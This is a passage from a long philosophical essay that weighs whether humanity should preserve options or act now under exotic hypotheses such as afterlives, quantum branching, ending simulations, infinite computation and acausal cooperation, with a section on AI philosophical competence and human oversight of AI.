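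The same critic made a simple version of the convergence claim, arguing that people who care about larger universes and people who care only about this one should probably both avoid wasting this universe's resources for now. Dai's answer shows how this claim can mislead, because people who keep the resources but never learn what to do with them have not kept the option in any useful sense.

In November 2025, Dai collected years of such worries in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. A problem is "legible" if company leaders, officials and voters can readily see that it matters. The list includes the possibility of influencing vastly larger universes, as well as more ordinary dangers. Power over space colonies or virtual worlds might corrupt people's values, or reveal that they were bad all along. Moral beliefs may often result from competition for status, and AI might manipulate people without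 anyone intending it. Dai's main fear, explained in replies to readers, is that people will deploy AGI while those in charge are unaware of some of these problems.

One reader objected that exotic problems like the one about larger universes don't need solving before someone builds an aligned AI. The reader added that the longer a problem circulates without a clear story of how it leads to catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. The first point is good as long as people stay able and willing to reflect after AGI arrives. The second is weaker in this case, because a civilization that never thought of larger universes, or dismissed them because of a bad argument, wouldn't notice any catastrophe.

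#### Will AI become good at philosophy anyway?

Dai's proposal would be unnecessary if philosophical skill came with intelligence. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives roughly 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, not philosophy, but the general intelligence it produced can do some philosophy. A superintelligence might also gain philosophical skill as a side effect. Bentham's Bulldog places current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates.

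If the skill doesn't come by default, developers could try to train it. In one plan, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those systems grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being better at recognizing good philosophy than at producing it. In another plan, from Carl Shulman, developers would build several superintelligences that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity, and test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting. They would then trust the most accurate ones on questions whose answers nobody can check.

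Both plans depend on a skill carrying over to questions where nobody can test it. Bentham's Bulldog admits that careful reasoning may only make beliefs consistent, which would leave a system with bad starting points still wrong. If so, Kantian and utilitarian systems could keep improving forever without agreeing. Shulman's plan can find the method that best predicts experimental results, but good moral judgement may require something that no experiment tests.

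Exotic hypotheses are an especially hard case because their conclusions sound absurd. A discussion on Forethought's podcast raised the concern that people could lock in something mediocre if they reject an AI's moral conclusions for seeming weird. A human grader would probably mark down an AI that recommended trying to influence another universe. Doing so would be right if the AI's argument were a version of Pascal's mugging and disastrous if it were sound, and the grader might not be able to tell which it was.

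Making AI somewhat better at philosophy could be dangerous too. In a comment on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai observes that almost nobody trusts today's AI to do philosophy because it is so bad at it, and worries that progress on the easier problems would create a false sense of security. Dai also thinks it is much easier to make an AI look competent at philosophy than to make it competent. For these reasons, Dai would rather pause or stop AI development, and sees improving AI's philosophical competence as only part of the fallback plan.

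Either plan would need much more work than people now do on it. *AI Philosophy Competition*, a 2026 announcement, offers $11,000 in prizes.

### Humanity refuses advanced technology

A permanent refusal to build advanced AI would prevent an AI takeover and make most of the lock-in mechanisms above impossible. It would also rule out endless computation, new universes and, if we live in a simulation, any escape that requires great technical skill. The afterlife hypothesis would be less affected, because people would still be born and die with or without computers. Acausal influence would also be less affected, because it works through choices that people already make.

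If one generation declines to build superintelligence for now, the next is free to reconsider, and the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. But other risks add up in the meantime. If humanity without advanced technology faced a 0.1% chance of extinction each century, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million. A refusal that nobody enforced would probably fail long before then, because any single country could decide to build superintelligence. Making the refusal permanent might require a world government so entrenched that it would close the options in other ways.

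Even so, a permanent refusal may be better than going ahead if a civilization with advanced AI would be more likely to misuse an exotic opportunity than to use it well. A long pause would be better still if people used it to improve those odds. Dai hopes to return to AI philosophy when people are much smarter on average and better understand how philosophical reasoning works.

### How little time there may be to grow wise

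Two leading AI companies now defend human control in terms close to the convergence claim. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that explains how its Claude models should behave and why. When aims conflict, the models should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could loosen as safety methods and human capabilities improve. They argue that people may be unable to control an AI they cannot understand, even if it is perfectly aligned.

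These commitments mainly address the danger of an AI takeover. Human oversight lets people correct an AI with bad goals, but it also lets a small group use an obedient AI to entrench itself, and it doesn't make the overseers better at philosophy. Oversight can be compatible with Dai's wish for AI that does not merely defer, because an AI can tell its users that their reasoning is wrong and still let them switch it off. The two conflict only if the users refuse to listen, and then someone has to decide whether human error or unchecked AI is the greater danger.

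Meanwhile, forecasters expect very capable AI soon. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the group's November 10, 2026 update, all its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

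Nobody can expect humanity to settle the ethics of infinity by then, given how much Carlsmith thinks it would have to learn first. Even if the forecasters are off by twenty years, people would have to make decisions about AI with roughly the philosophy they have now. A plan that requires humanity to become wise before it builds powerful AI therefore depends on a long delay. Without that delay, humanity would have to become wise afterward, and the urgent task is to keep that possible.

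The delays so far may help engineers fix a known fault, but they are far too short for a civilization to change its mind about what matters. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

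Dai suspects that short pauses are worth surprisingly little compared with long ones, because AI could go wrong in many separate ways. Suppose there are ten problems, each with a 30% chance of ruining the future if unsolved. With none solved, the chance of a good outcome is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Solving one raises it to only 4%, while solving the tenth after the other nine raises it from 70% to 100%. On these numbers, most of the benefit of a pause comes from solving the last few problems. A pause long enough to solve only one or two barely helps, although it could still be worthwhile if it made a longer pause easier to agree on.

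If a long pause isn't feasible, people can still try to postpone particular decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major treaties on space or the rights of digital beings should lapse unless governments renew them, and that governments should temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources in space. It also suggests spreading power over AGI so that no single country or company dominates. These measures don't require anyone to know which exotic hypothesis is true, and a later generation that finds out could still act on the answer. But AI companies and governments would have to adopt them before the first lock-in, and whoever is ahead then will have the most to lose by agreeing.

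## Which hypotheses reward acting now instead of waiting?

Waiting does no harm if a later generation can still get everything this one passed up, but on some exotic hypotheses it can't. In the simple model above, preserving options beats a direct bet only if its net gain, δ(*w* − *b*), exceeds the bet's gain, *d*. Religion, quantum mechanics and the simulation argument each suggest a way this condition could fail.

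### Evangelism and the afterlife

Shiller uses Pascal's wager to argue that donors should fund evangelism. Shiller doesn't find any religion of heaven and hell particularly plausible, but thinks it would be overconfident to give them no chance at all, because they are coherent and each major one has some extremely intelligent believers. If one of them might be true, saving a single soul is worth more than ending factory farming forever or ensuring that a trillion more generations survive. Shiller thinks the same conclusion would follow if heaven had a large enough finite value, so objections to infinite value don't defeat the argument.

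Some donors have followed this reasoning. *The Infinite vs Reality* (2019) describes someone who wanted to do the most good and kept finding larger groups to help: fish, then insects, then future generations. The donor eventually supported Christian missionaries because the payoff of a saved soul was infinite, and picked Christianity because it was the most popular religion. Christians for Impact's career guide *Missions* makes an expected value argument from a verse in John's Gospel that promises eternal life to believers, and recommends working for effective missionary organizations.

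This hypothesis gives a reason to act now, because about 60 million people die every year and, on the traditional doctrine, nothing can change a person's fate after death. A mature civilization that identified the true religion in the year 2500 could do nothing for people who died in 2030, so for them *w*, the chance of using the opportunity well, is zero. Early evangelism may also reach more people over time, because new members may convert others. Christians for Impact cites an estimate that around 100 million people belong to rapidly multiplying church movements.

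The reply is that a longer future holds more people to save, which is the reasoning behind the ranking of charities described earlier from *Philanthropy With Infinite Stakes*. Some invented numbers show how strong this reasoning can be. Suppose a religion is true and a donation to missionaries would bring ten additional people to heaven. The same money spent on preventing extinction would raise the chance of a long future by one in a million. That future would contain 10¹¹ more people, roughly as many as have ever lived, and 30% of them would reach heaven. Preventing extinction then adds 10⁻⁶ × 10¹¹ × 0.3 = 30,000 people to heaven in expectation, 3,000 times as many as the missionaries would. The probability that the religion is true doesn't affect this comparison, because both figures assume that it is.

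Counting people this way works even if each eternity in heaven is infinitely valuable, because in Ord's hyperreal numbers 30,000ω is more than 10ω. Bostrom's extended decision rule gives no guidance if heaven and hell already have inhabitants, because it ignores worlds with infinite amounts of both good and bad.

The result depends heavily on what the religion teaches. In the table below, a person in heaven counts as 1, a person in hell as −1, and a person who ceases to exist as 0.

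| Doctrine | Ten conversions now | Survival spending |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of future people reach heaven, and the rest cease to exist | 10 | 30,000 |
| 30% of future people reach heaven, and the rest go to hell | 20 | −40,000 |
| Everyone reaches heaven | 0 | 100,000 |
| The world ends soon regardless, and the unsaved cease to exist | 10 | 0 |

In the second row, a conversion counts double because it moves someone from hell to heaven, and a longer future does harm because it sends more people to hell than to heaven. Some philosophers argue that common beliefs about hell, together with a cautious attitude to risk, imply that people shouldn't even have children. Instead of preaching today, a believer who accepts the second row could try to raise the share of future people who reach heaven. If humanity is going to survive anyway and the money could raise that share by one in a billion, 100 people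 would go to heaven instead of hell. That counts for 200, ten times as much as the conversions now. *Christians and effective altruism* suggests a project such as this, guiding the global church and making sure it lasts.

The last row reverses the original result. If God will end the world soon whatever anyone does, spending on survival adds nobody to heaven, and a donor can reach only the people alive now. But a donor would need great confidence in this doctrine to switch to evangelism, because survival spending did 3,000 times as much good in the first row. It still does more good unless the chance of a long future, given that the religion is true, is below 1 in 3,000. A believer who is certain that the end is near should therefore evangelize, but on these numbers an outsider who regards an imminent end as one of several things the religion might imply should still fund survival.

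Belief in providence has a similar effect. *Christians and effective altruism* points out that the case for longtermism is much weaker if God guarantees that humanity will survive and that the future will be good. Trying to prevent extinction would then achieve nothing, because extinction would be impossible.

The reply also assumes that creating a new person who goes to heaven is as good as saving someone who already exists. Many people would deny this, since someone who is never born isn't deprived of heaven. On their view, survival spending has no value in any row where it currently wins, and evangelism is better whenever some living people would otherwise be lost.

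Sampson's *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell* considers the objection that religions with infinite stakes are all equally good bets. He replies that nobody would be indifferent between a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of infinite bliss and one with a 1 in 3 chance. He concludes that donors should divide their money among religions in proportion to how probable each one is.

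The ticket example shows that probability matters, but it doesn't support dividing the money, because someone who could buy only one kind of ticket would always buy the better one. Dividing the money makes sense only if each religion's missionaries achieve less with each additional dollar. Missionaries for rival religions can also undo each other's work. If someone gives one religion a 3% chance of being true and its rival a 2% chance, and each condemns the other's followers, converting a person from the rival improves that person's chance of heaven by only one percentage point.

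Sampson defends a substantial probability of hell partly by noting that 57% of people are Christians or Muslims. He also estimates that about 6% of philosophers believe in hell. The religious numbers are weak evidence, since Christians and Muslims traditionally disagree about who is saved, so at least one of the two groups is wrong about that. Critics add that hell is the kind of story people might invent to control others.

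The afterlife hypothesis therefore favors survival if the future is long, most people are not headed for hell, and creating new people counts morally. If any of these conditions fails, waiting can be much worse than acting now.

### Branching worlds

On the branching hypothesis, waiting is worse than acting now, even under favorable assumptions. Suppose a device makes ten quantum measurements in a row. The first splits the world in two. The second happens in both worlds and makes four, and after the tenth there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If each world has the full value the original would have had, the device has multiplied the value of everything that happens afterward by 1,024.

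A mature civilization can't make up for failing to split early, however many worlds it creates later. If it makes *M* further splits, the total grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *M* without the early device and 2 to the power of *M* + 10 with it, so the ten early splits still multiply the total by 1,024. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, making survival certain multiplies expected value by only 1.25, while a single split doubles it.

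A very low credence doesn't change this. Shiller suggests a credence of at least one in a quintillion (10⁻¹⁸), which comes from giving a one-in-a-million chance to each of three assumptions: that some many-worlds interpretation is true, that the simple splitting version of it is true, and that splitting doubles value. A thousand splits would multiply value by about 10³⁰¹, and so expected value by about 10²⁸³ even at that credence. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is 10²⁰⁰ times less likely than that would still calculate an enormous gain.

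The project costs so little that people with ordinary budgets can put on a pair of sunglasses and still donate to prevent pandemics. But a fanatic would want to spend every additional dollar on faster splitting devices, so defenders of the convergence claim have to argue against the hypothesis itself.

#### Weighting the branches

The most important reply, from Christiano, is that under the Born rule the weights of the new worlds add up to the weight of the old one. The 1,024 worlds together would then be worth no more than the original, and the early device would achieve nothing.

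A commenter named Carl gave this reply under *How to Create Immensely Valuable New Worlds by Donning Your Sunglasses*. Suppose the world splits into A and B, with equal weight, and B then splits into C and D. Under standard many-worlds theory, a person should care equally, before the splits, about happiness in A and in B, and twice as much about happiness in A as in C or D alone. The second split could double total value only if it also doubled the value of A. But A has already separated from B by then, and nothing that happens in B physically affects A.

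Schwitzgebel answered that the person's happiness would not double, but that someone in B would have created a world, an immensely valuable act that nobody performed in A. A person who valued each new world at $10 might spend all their money on making worlds. But no bookmaker could offer that person a set of bets that guaranteed a loss, and such bets are the usual way to show that ignoring the Born rule is irrational. Schwitzgebel also pointed out that people who learn that something hugely improbable has just happened don't conclude that their world is now worth much less.

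That observation is correct, but the weighted view can explain it. People inside a branch choose among futures that all descend from it, and dividing the weight of all those futures by the same number leaves their ranking unchanged, so they have no reason to treat their world as less valuable. The falling weight matters only when someone adds up value across branches, as the argument for creating more branches requires.

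Experiments also count against one defense of weighting branches equally, the claim that the number of branches determines probabilities. Suppose quantum theory gives an outcome a 90% chance, and physicists repeat the experiment 100 times and see that outcome 90 times. If the claim were true, each result would have a 50% chance, and the chance of getting that outcome at least 90 times would be below 1 in 10¹⁶. More repetitions would soon lower the claim's probability below even Shiller's minimum credence. But Schwitzgebel accepts the Born rule for prediction and counts branches equally only when valuing them. No experiment can refute that combination, so the objection to it has to be moral, and the original calculation still applies to a fanatic who gives it any ordinary probability.

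#### Splitting that happens anyway

A splitting device adds nothing if the number of splits is the same whatever anyone does. Schwitzgebel calls the idea that the number is fixed Conservation of Splitting, and he sees no reason to accept it, since people can run more or fewer quantum experiments. In the discussion, Christiano suggested that the amount of splitting probably is constant on a sensible version of the theory, and that people could more easily affect how often worlds merge.

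The reply that splitting is extremely common works only if deliberate splits replace others that would have happened anyway. Ten additional splits would multiply the total number of branches by 1,024, even if the background already produced a trillion splits a second. Replacement is plausible for the sunglasses, because a photon that doesn't hit the lens will hit sand or skin and take part in a quantum event there. It is harder to show for every device that a determined fanatic might build.

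Another version of the reply is that if decisions result from quantum events, a world in which someone builds the device may exist alongside one in which the same person doesn't. One reader of Shiller's post concluded that no decision could change the total across all the worlds. If that were true, famine relief would be pointless too, so the argument can't be a reason to prefer one charity to another.

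#### Rivals that grow faster

The commenter who had defended less foolish plans against Shiller also gave a reply that accepts nearly all of the fanatic's argument. If rapid growth makes a hypothesis dominate, there are better candidates than simple branching. For instance, universes might endlessly produce baby universes, and our world might be a simulation or by-product of that growing collection. Every choice we make would then recur in endless identical copies, and the value of good ordinary choices would grow as the collection grew.

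Suppose branching doubles value at each step and a rival hypothesis quadruples it. After *n* steps, the rival offers 2<sup>*n*</sup> times as much value, so after 60 steps it has the larger expected value even if it is a quintillion times less likely. A fanatic who follows the largest numbers should therefore abandon the sunglasses.

Another reader doubted that anyone could compare such pictures of reality, since they disagree about what it means for something to exist. Shiller replied that a lollipop tastes equally good whichever picture is true, so its taste gives us a common unit. That seems right for a single lollipop, but it doesn't settle how many lollipops to count. The growth argument is weak for a different reason, which is that some hypothesis always grows faster than the current favorite. The argument therefore removes the reason for preferring branching without giving a fanatic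 a stable reason to prefer survival.

Branching is thus the clearest exception to the convergence claim if one accepts the hypothesis as Shiller states it, but it does not affect priorities for anyone who weights branches. Schwitzgebel did not recommend the beach either, and ended the essay by saying he had donated to Oxfam out of guilt at having made the argument.

### Simulations that end soon

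The simulation hypothesis also weakens the case for waiting, because if we are simulated, there may be no later age to wait for. Its best-known defense is Bostrom's argument about ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilization simulates its own history. He argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of the survivors want to, or we are probably in one. According to *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, he recommends dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three, which makes the chance that we are simulated about one in three.

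In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson concludes that if we might be living in a simulation, we should, all else equal, "live more for today". Detailed simulations take a lot of resources, so many would probably cover only a short time or a small place. His example is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium that might last a single night, created so that one guest from the future can attend. A simulated guest who knew this would have little reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would include neither. We don't know that we are at such a party, but if few simulations last through all of human history, our world is more likely to end soon than we thought.

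He also advises caring less about distant people, since some of them might be crude programs. He suggests being entertaining, and keeping famous people happy because the simulators may be playing them. Some of his other advice is closer to the convergence claim. Simulators probably prefer worlds that resemble their own past, which led to great wealth and power, so we should want our world to look as if it is heading the same way.

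By itself, the shift toward the present is mild. If there is a one-in-three chance that the world will end soon and nothing we do can prevent it, work for the long-term future keeps two-thirds of its expected value. Helping distant strangers also keeps two-thirds of its expected value if there is a one-in-three chance that they are extras. For a fanatic comparing an astronomical future with a single life saved today, a one-third reduction in the future's expected value would hardly matter.

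Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) finds a much larger effect by considering how many copies of us there might be. If simulated Earths greatly outnumber real ones, a person who decides to relieve suffering today also does so in all the simulations. A person who decides to improve the far future succeeds only on the real Earth, because the simulations stop first. The essay compares the two kinds of action using these quantities:

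- *E* is the amount of conscious experience on a planet like ours in the next century or two.
- *N* is the average amount of experience that a civilization's computers will later support.
- *F* is the share of that later computing devoted to simulating planets that are close to settling space.
- *T* is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of future digital experience than the same amount of present experience.
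- *D* is a discount for how hard it is to influence the far future reliably.

For each real planet, the simulations contain *F* × *N* of experience like ours. A short-term action therefore reaches *E* + *FN* in total. A long-term action reaches *N*, adjusted by *T* and *D*. Dividing the second by the first gives the advantage of long-term action:

*T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*)

In the essay's guesses, *T* is 10⁴, *D* is 10⁻³, *F* is 10⁻⁶, and *E*/*N* might be below 10⁻³⁰. If nobody ran simulations, *F* would be zero and long-term action would be at least 10³¹ times as valuable as short-term action. With *F* at 10⁻⁶, that ratio falls to 10⁷. A larger future would not restore it, because the ratio can't exceed *TD*/*F* however large *N* becomes.

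With so many copies of us, short-term action has an astronomical effect. This answers the objection that we should act as if we were on the real Earth because only there can we have such an effect. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, a 1% or even 0.01% credence in the simulation hypothesis is enough for the argument to work. The argument also doesn't require acausal influence. Someone who identifies with only one copy should think they are probably simulated and discount the far future for that reason, which leads to the same formula.

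The long term is still ahead. With the essay's values, the product of *T* and *D* is 10, and *F* is a share that can't exceed 1, so the long term's advantage never falls below 10. Short-term action comes out ahead only if the far future is much harder to influence or less intense than in the essay's estimates. If *T* were 1 and *D* were 10⁻⁷, short-term action would be ten times as good.

*D* is the product of two guessed factors, 0.1 because it is harder to tell whether an action will help or harm in the long run, and 0.01 because later generations may override what we do. The essay acknowledges that much of the second discount may not apply to preventing extinction, since later generations must exist before they can override anything. Removing that factor entirely would raise the advantage to 10⁹. For people who want humanity to survive, then, the argument still strongly favors preserving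 options, though by far less than they might have thought. Extinction could also matter less if simulators would rerun the history.

The estimates assume that most simulations are short. The essay supports this by comparing simulations to companies and computer processes, most of which are short-lived. A computer can also run many brief simulations with the computing resources needed for one long one. But nobody knows what simulators want, and if they mostly ran complete histories, *F* would be tiny and the far future would regain most of its advantage.

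### Research that might end the simulation

The convergence claim recommends learning more, which might include learning whether we are in a simulation. In 2012, physicists at the University of Washington proposed looking for signs of one in high-energy cosmic rays. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene argues that such an experiment could lead to the simulation being shut down. He compares it to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette, where surviving is only weak evidence that the gun is empty, and a player who is shot can't use what the test revealed.

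Greene's reasoning depends on why anyone would simulate us. A historian might run many simulations to find out what caused the First World War. If the simulated people discovered they were simulated and changed their behavior, their history would no longer help explain the original, and the historian might shut the simulation down. This case violates an assumption of Good's theorem, because making the observation changes the outcome that matters.

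Greene's argument requires only a small risk, since no physics laboratory would run a collision with a 0.001% chance of destroying everything unless the rewards were extreme. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a one-in-three chance that we are simulated, a 1% chance that the experiment would reveal it, and a 10% chance that the simulators would then shut us down. The experiment would have a 1 in 3,000 chance of ending the world, which is greater than the 1 in 10,000 that Sampson quotes for all natural existential risks over the next century.

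The 10% is the most doubtful of the three. *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) criticizes the version of the argument that Greene published in the *New York Times*. Simulators who could create whole universes and detect the moment of discovery would surely notice a warning printed in a major newspaper several years earlier. They would presumably have run thousands or millions of similar worlds whose inhabitants thought of the same experiments. It would be strange for simulators to keep losing simulations at that stage without doing anything to prevent it.

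Other critics argue that the discovery would hardly change ordinary life. People would still face wars, pandemics and climate change, and many already believe that an agent created the world. The simulators might also suspect that they are simulated themselves and want to see how people react to finding out. They might shut down the simulations in which nobody looks. If that were as likely as the response Greene fears, avoiding the experiment would be no safer than running it.

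Greene's advice fits the convergence claim, provided the claim doesn't assume that more knowledge is always better. Postponing an experiment is reversible, but being shut down is not, so someone unsure about the risk has a reason to leave the experiment to a wiser civilization.

A more serious problem arises if reaching maturity causes a simulation to be shut down. An advanced simulated civilization might run ancestor simulations of its own, whose inhabitants might do the same, and the computer at the bottom would have to support all of them. The simplest way to limit that load would be to shut down any simulation that reaches this stage. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) describes a related possibility, in which a simulation of the period around the invention of AGI stops soon after AGI arrives. In either case, reaching maturity would bring a simulated civilization no reward,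 and *w* would be close to zero.

Greene suggests that a mature civilization could avoid the first danger by not running ancestor simulations. Other technology also needs computing power, but a limited and predictable amount. The second danger has no such remedy if the simulators always stop at AGI. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* considers the possibility of a pleasant afterlife in another simulation. Greene compares hopes for one to speculative theology.

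If a simulation is likely to be shut down when its civilization reaches maturity, the simulation hypothesis favors enjoying the present or postponing AGI. It favors trying to escape only if someone can name an action that makes escape more likely, and nobody has named a credible one.

### Infinite computation and baby universes

Endless computers and laboratory universes are different because nobody alive can make either. Trying to make them today could only fund some early research, so *d* is tiny. A mature civilization would know whether physics allows them and could easily repeat that research. Even Shiller ranked research on positronium computers below evangelism and branching, and suggested it might be better to create more branches and hope that people in some of them would work it out.

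Delay also loses very little value. A computer that produced benefits worth 1 a day forever would have a total value of ω in Ord's notation. Starting it 10,000 years late would lose about 3.65 million units of value. Raising the chance of ever building it by one in a billion would gain ω/10⁹, which is larger than any finite number. A fanatic should therefore accept any finite delay in return for any ordinary improvement in the odds. The expansion of the universe puts galaxies out of reach in the meantime, but Carlsmith suggests that one galaxy might be enough.

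Delaying the creation of a baby universe loses even less. It would have its own space and time, so one created in a thousand years could be just as large and last just as long as one created today. A civilization that could make one universe a year for a billion years would lose only a millionth of the total by starting a thousand years later. An early attempt would also be more dangerous, since its makers could not correct a universe that turned out to contain mostly suffering.

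These two hypotheses therefore strongly support the convergence claim, provided that survivors are more likely to use the technology well than badly. The main exception is research whose results people need before making an irreversible decision. If a government were about to permanently ban all work on new universes, or to fill space with machines that left no room for endless computation, it would be worth first finding out whether creating universes or computing endlessly was possible.

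Survivors would also have to want to pursue these sources of value. A reader of Shiller's post, who had even larger infinities in mind, guessed that doubling the resources our descendants devote to them would be about as good as halving the risk of extinction, and pointed out that far fewer people work on increasing those resources. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, which increases the chance of success by an eighth. If doubling the resources doubled the chance of success, it would do eight times as much good. But if one well-equipped laboratory is enough, more resources would add little, and success would depend on whether anyone builds one.

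## What if our choices already have infinite influence?

Endless computers and laboratory universes can only be built in the future, if at all. On the acausal hypothesis, people may already be influencing infinite value with every choice, so there is no later opportunity to wait for. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith would still leave the matter to a wiser civilization. If he had to guess, he would expect that civilization's infinite projects to start with acausal influence rather than hypercomputers or Catholicism. His advice is sound only if people still have this influence after waiting, and some ways of becoming wiser might destroy it.

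### Choices as evidence

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by its expected value, using the probability each outcome would have if you learned that you had performed the act. Causal decision theory, which counts only an act's effects, usually recommends the same thing, because most acts are evidence only about their own effects. The two theories disagree when an act is also evidence about something it can't affect, such as what a similar person has decided on a distant planet.

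Carlsmith imagines a choice between a family vacation and a $5,000 donation that saves a life. If only a million similar people faced this choice elsewhere, a donor might reasonably expect 600,000 of them to give, while someone who took the vacation might expect only 500,000 to. Giving is then evidence of 100,000 additional lives saved and 100,000 additional vacations forgone, though the donor causes none of this. If infinitely many people face the choice, even a very weak correlation makes both numbers infinite, and by the same reasoning every papercut comes with infinite pain.

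A standard objection is that evidential reasoning confuses bad news with bad effects. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) discusses an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In an imaginary study, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. The cause is a gene that also makes people chew gum. Chewing lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it. Yet a naive evidential reasoner would avoid gum, because chewing it is evidence of having the gene.

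Oesterheld answers that the people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it. Someone who decides based on the study is acting for a different reason, so their decision is little evidence about their genes. Some newer decision theories also recommend chewing the gum, and they still count the choices of similar reasoners. Philosophers remain divided. In a survey Oesterheld cites, about 30% gave the causal answer to the standard test case and about 20% gave the rival answer.

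### Does every option grow equally?

Duplicates who make the same choice multiply the value of every option equally, as the earlier ranking of charities assumed. A charity that saves two lives for $5,000 is still twice as good as one that saves a single life for the same amount, even when a billion duplicates face the choice. When the number is infinite, comparing the options requires a theory for ranking infinite worlds. Even without such a theory, it is hard to believe that two life-saving donations are no better than one.

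Bostrom develops this idea as "class action". He imagines infinitely many exact copies of a person spread through the cosmos and treats them as one agent, which he calls YOU. If one copy saves a drowning child, the infinite total of value does not change. But if every region of some enormous size contains a copy, and every copy saves a child, YOU add a long life to each region. This raises the density of value, meaning the average amount in a given volume of space and time.

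Evidential decision theory supports this way of counting, because saving one child is evidence that the other copies do the same. Bostrom adds that causal decision theorists could accept it as a purely moral principle. They would resemble rule consequentialists, who judge an act by what would happen if everyone accepted the rule behind it. To overcome infinitarian paralysis, class action must be combined with a rule such as ranking worlds by density, because the total value of an infinite world stays undefined however many copies act.

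If it works, class action also keeps more exotic projects from overriding ordinary priorities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cosmos is infinite and that class action is the right way to count. Saving a drowning child then has a 10% chance of doing infinite good, which is far higher than the 1 in 10²⁰ chance that a grant for positronium research succeeds. Bostrom hopes that what makes sense in this fairly mundane infinite scenario is close to what makes sense in a finite world.

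That protection disappears if some infinities are larger than others. In Ord's hyperreal notation, if counterparts of us in ω places each do a good deed worth 1, the total is worth ω. If each counterpart instead created a universe worth ω, the total would be ω × ω = ω², and even a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of ω² is worth more than ω. Bostrom's remedy is to ignore the larger infinities by stipulation, which preserves ordinary priorities but doesn't explain why they are right.

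Carlsmith considers whether infinite influence might "add up to normality", so that people live their usual lives in infinitely many places at once. He doubts it, because that result would require a settled theory of infinite ethics and because he expects our influence to extend beyond close copies to very different beings whose decisions still correlate with ours. The multiplication argument assumes that all the counterparts want the same thing. If they don't, a person's choice is also evidence about how they will treat what that person values.

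### Cooperation with agents who want other things

Oesterheld starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised. Twenty people who can't communicate each send in a letter, C or D. Sending C gives every other player $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Each player cares only about their own money.

| Your letter | The other 19 send C | The other 19 send D |
|---|---|---|
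| C | $38 | $0 |
| D | $43 | $5 |

Sending D earns a player $5 more than sending C, whatever the others do. But if all 20 players reason alike, they will all send the same letter, so the realistic outcomes are $38 each if they send C and $5 each if they send D. A player who knows this has a reason to send C, and Hofstadter calls such reasoning superrationality. Oesterheld thinks it rarely matters on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide.

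It could matter a great deal in a large enough universe. Imagine an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little remains. This agent can reduce it a little more, which is worth 1 to them, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents who value those things. Elsewhere, an agent who cares only about art lives in a world already full of art but also of misery. If the two reason alike, the first agent's generosity is evidence that the second will relieve the misery. The two never interact, but each does better by its own standards than if both had been selfish.

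The correlation can be weak. In Oesterheld's example, 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us on this question, but a billion others do, and our cooperation makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate. We can expect 10 million more cooperators as a result. He argues that this is not a Pascal's mugging, because with so many nearly independent agents, some of them very likely do respond. Similarly, a thousand lottery tickets that each have a 1% chance of winning will almost certainly include a winner.

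One doubt about the theory, raised by DiGiovanni (2025) in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, is that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. Cooperation would then mostly mean helping people who already want what we want. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts the argument for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL, the current name for Oesterheld's idea) in theory but denies that it should change what people do. To act on it, people would have to find out which values their distant counterparts hold, in what proportions, and what would serve those values. The post calls the existing arguments on these points very questionable.

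Lukas Finnveden's calculation in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* shows how much depends on this. He guesses that we would value a benefit to a random evolved civilization at about 18% of an equal benefit to our own values, because our values partly overlap. He also guesses that we correlate a third as strongly with civilizations that don't share our values as with those that do. Cooperation then adds a third of the remaining 82%, so the benefit to a random civilization counts for 0.18 + 0.82 × ⅓, or about 45%, two and a half times as much as before. If DiGiovanni is right and the correlation is a hundredth as strong, the figure rises only from 18% to about 19%.

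### What it would change today

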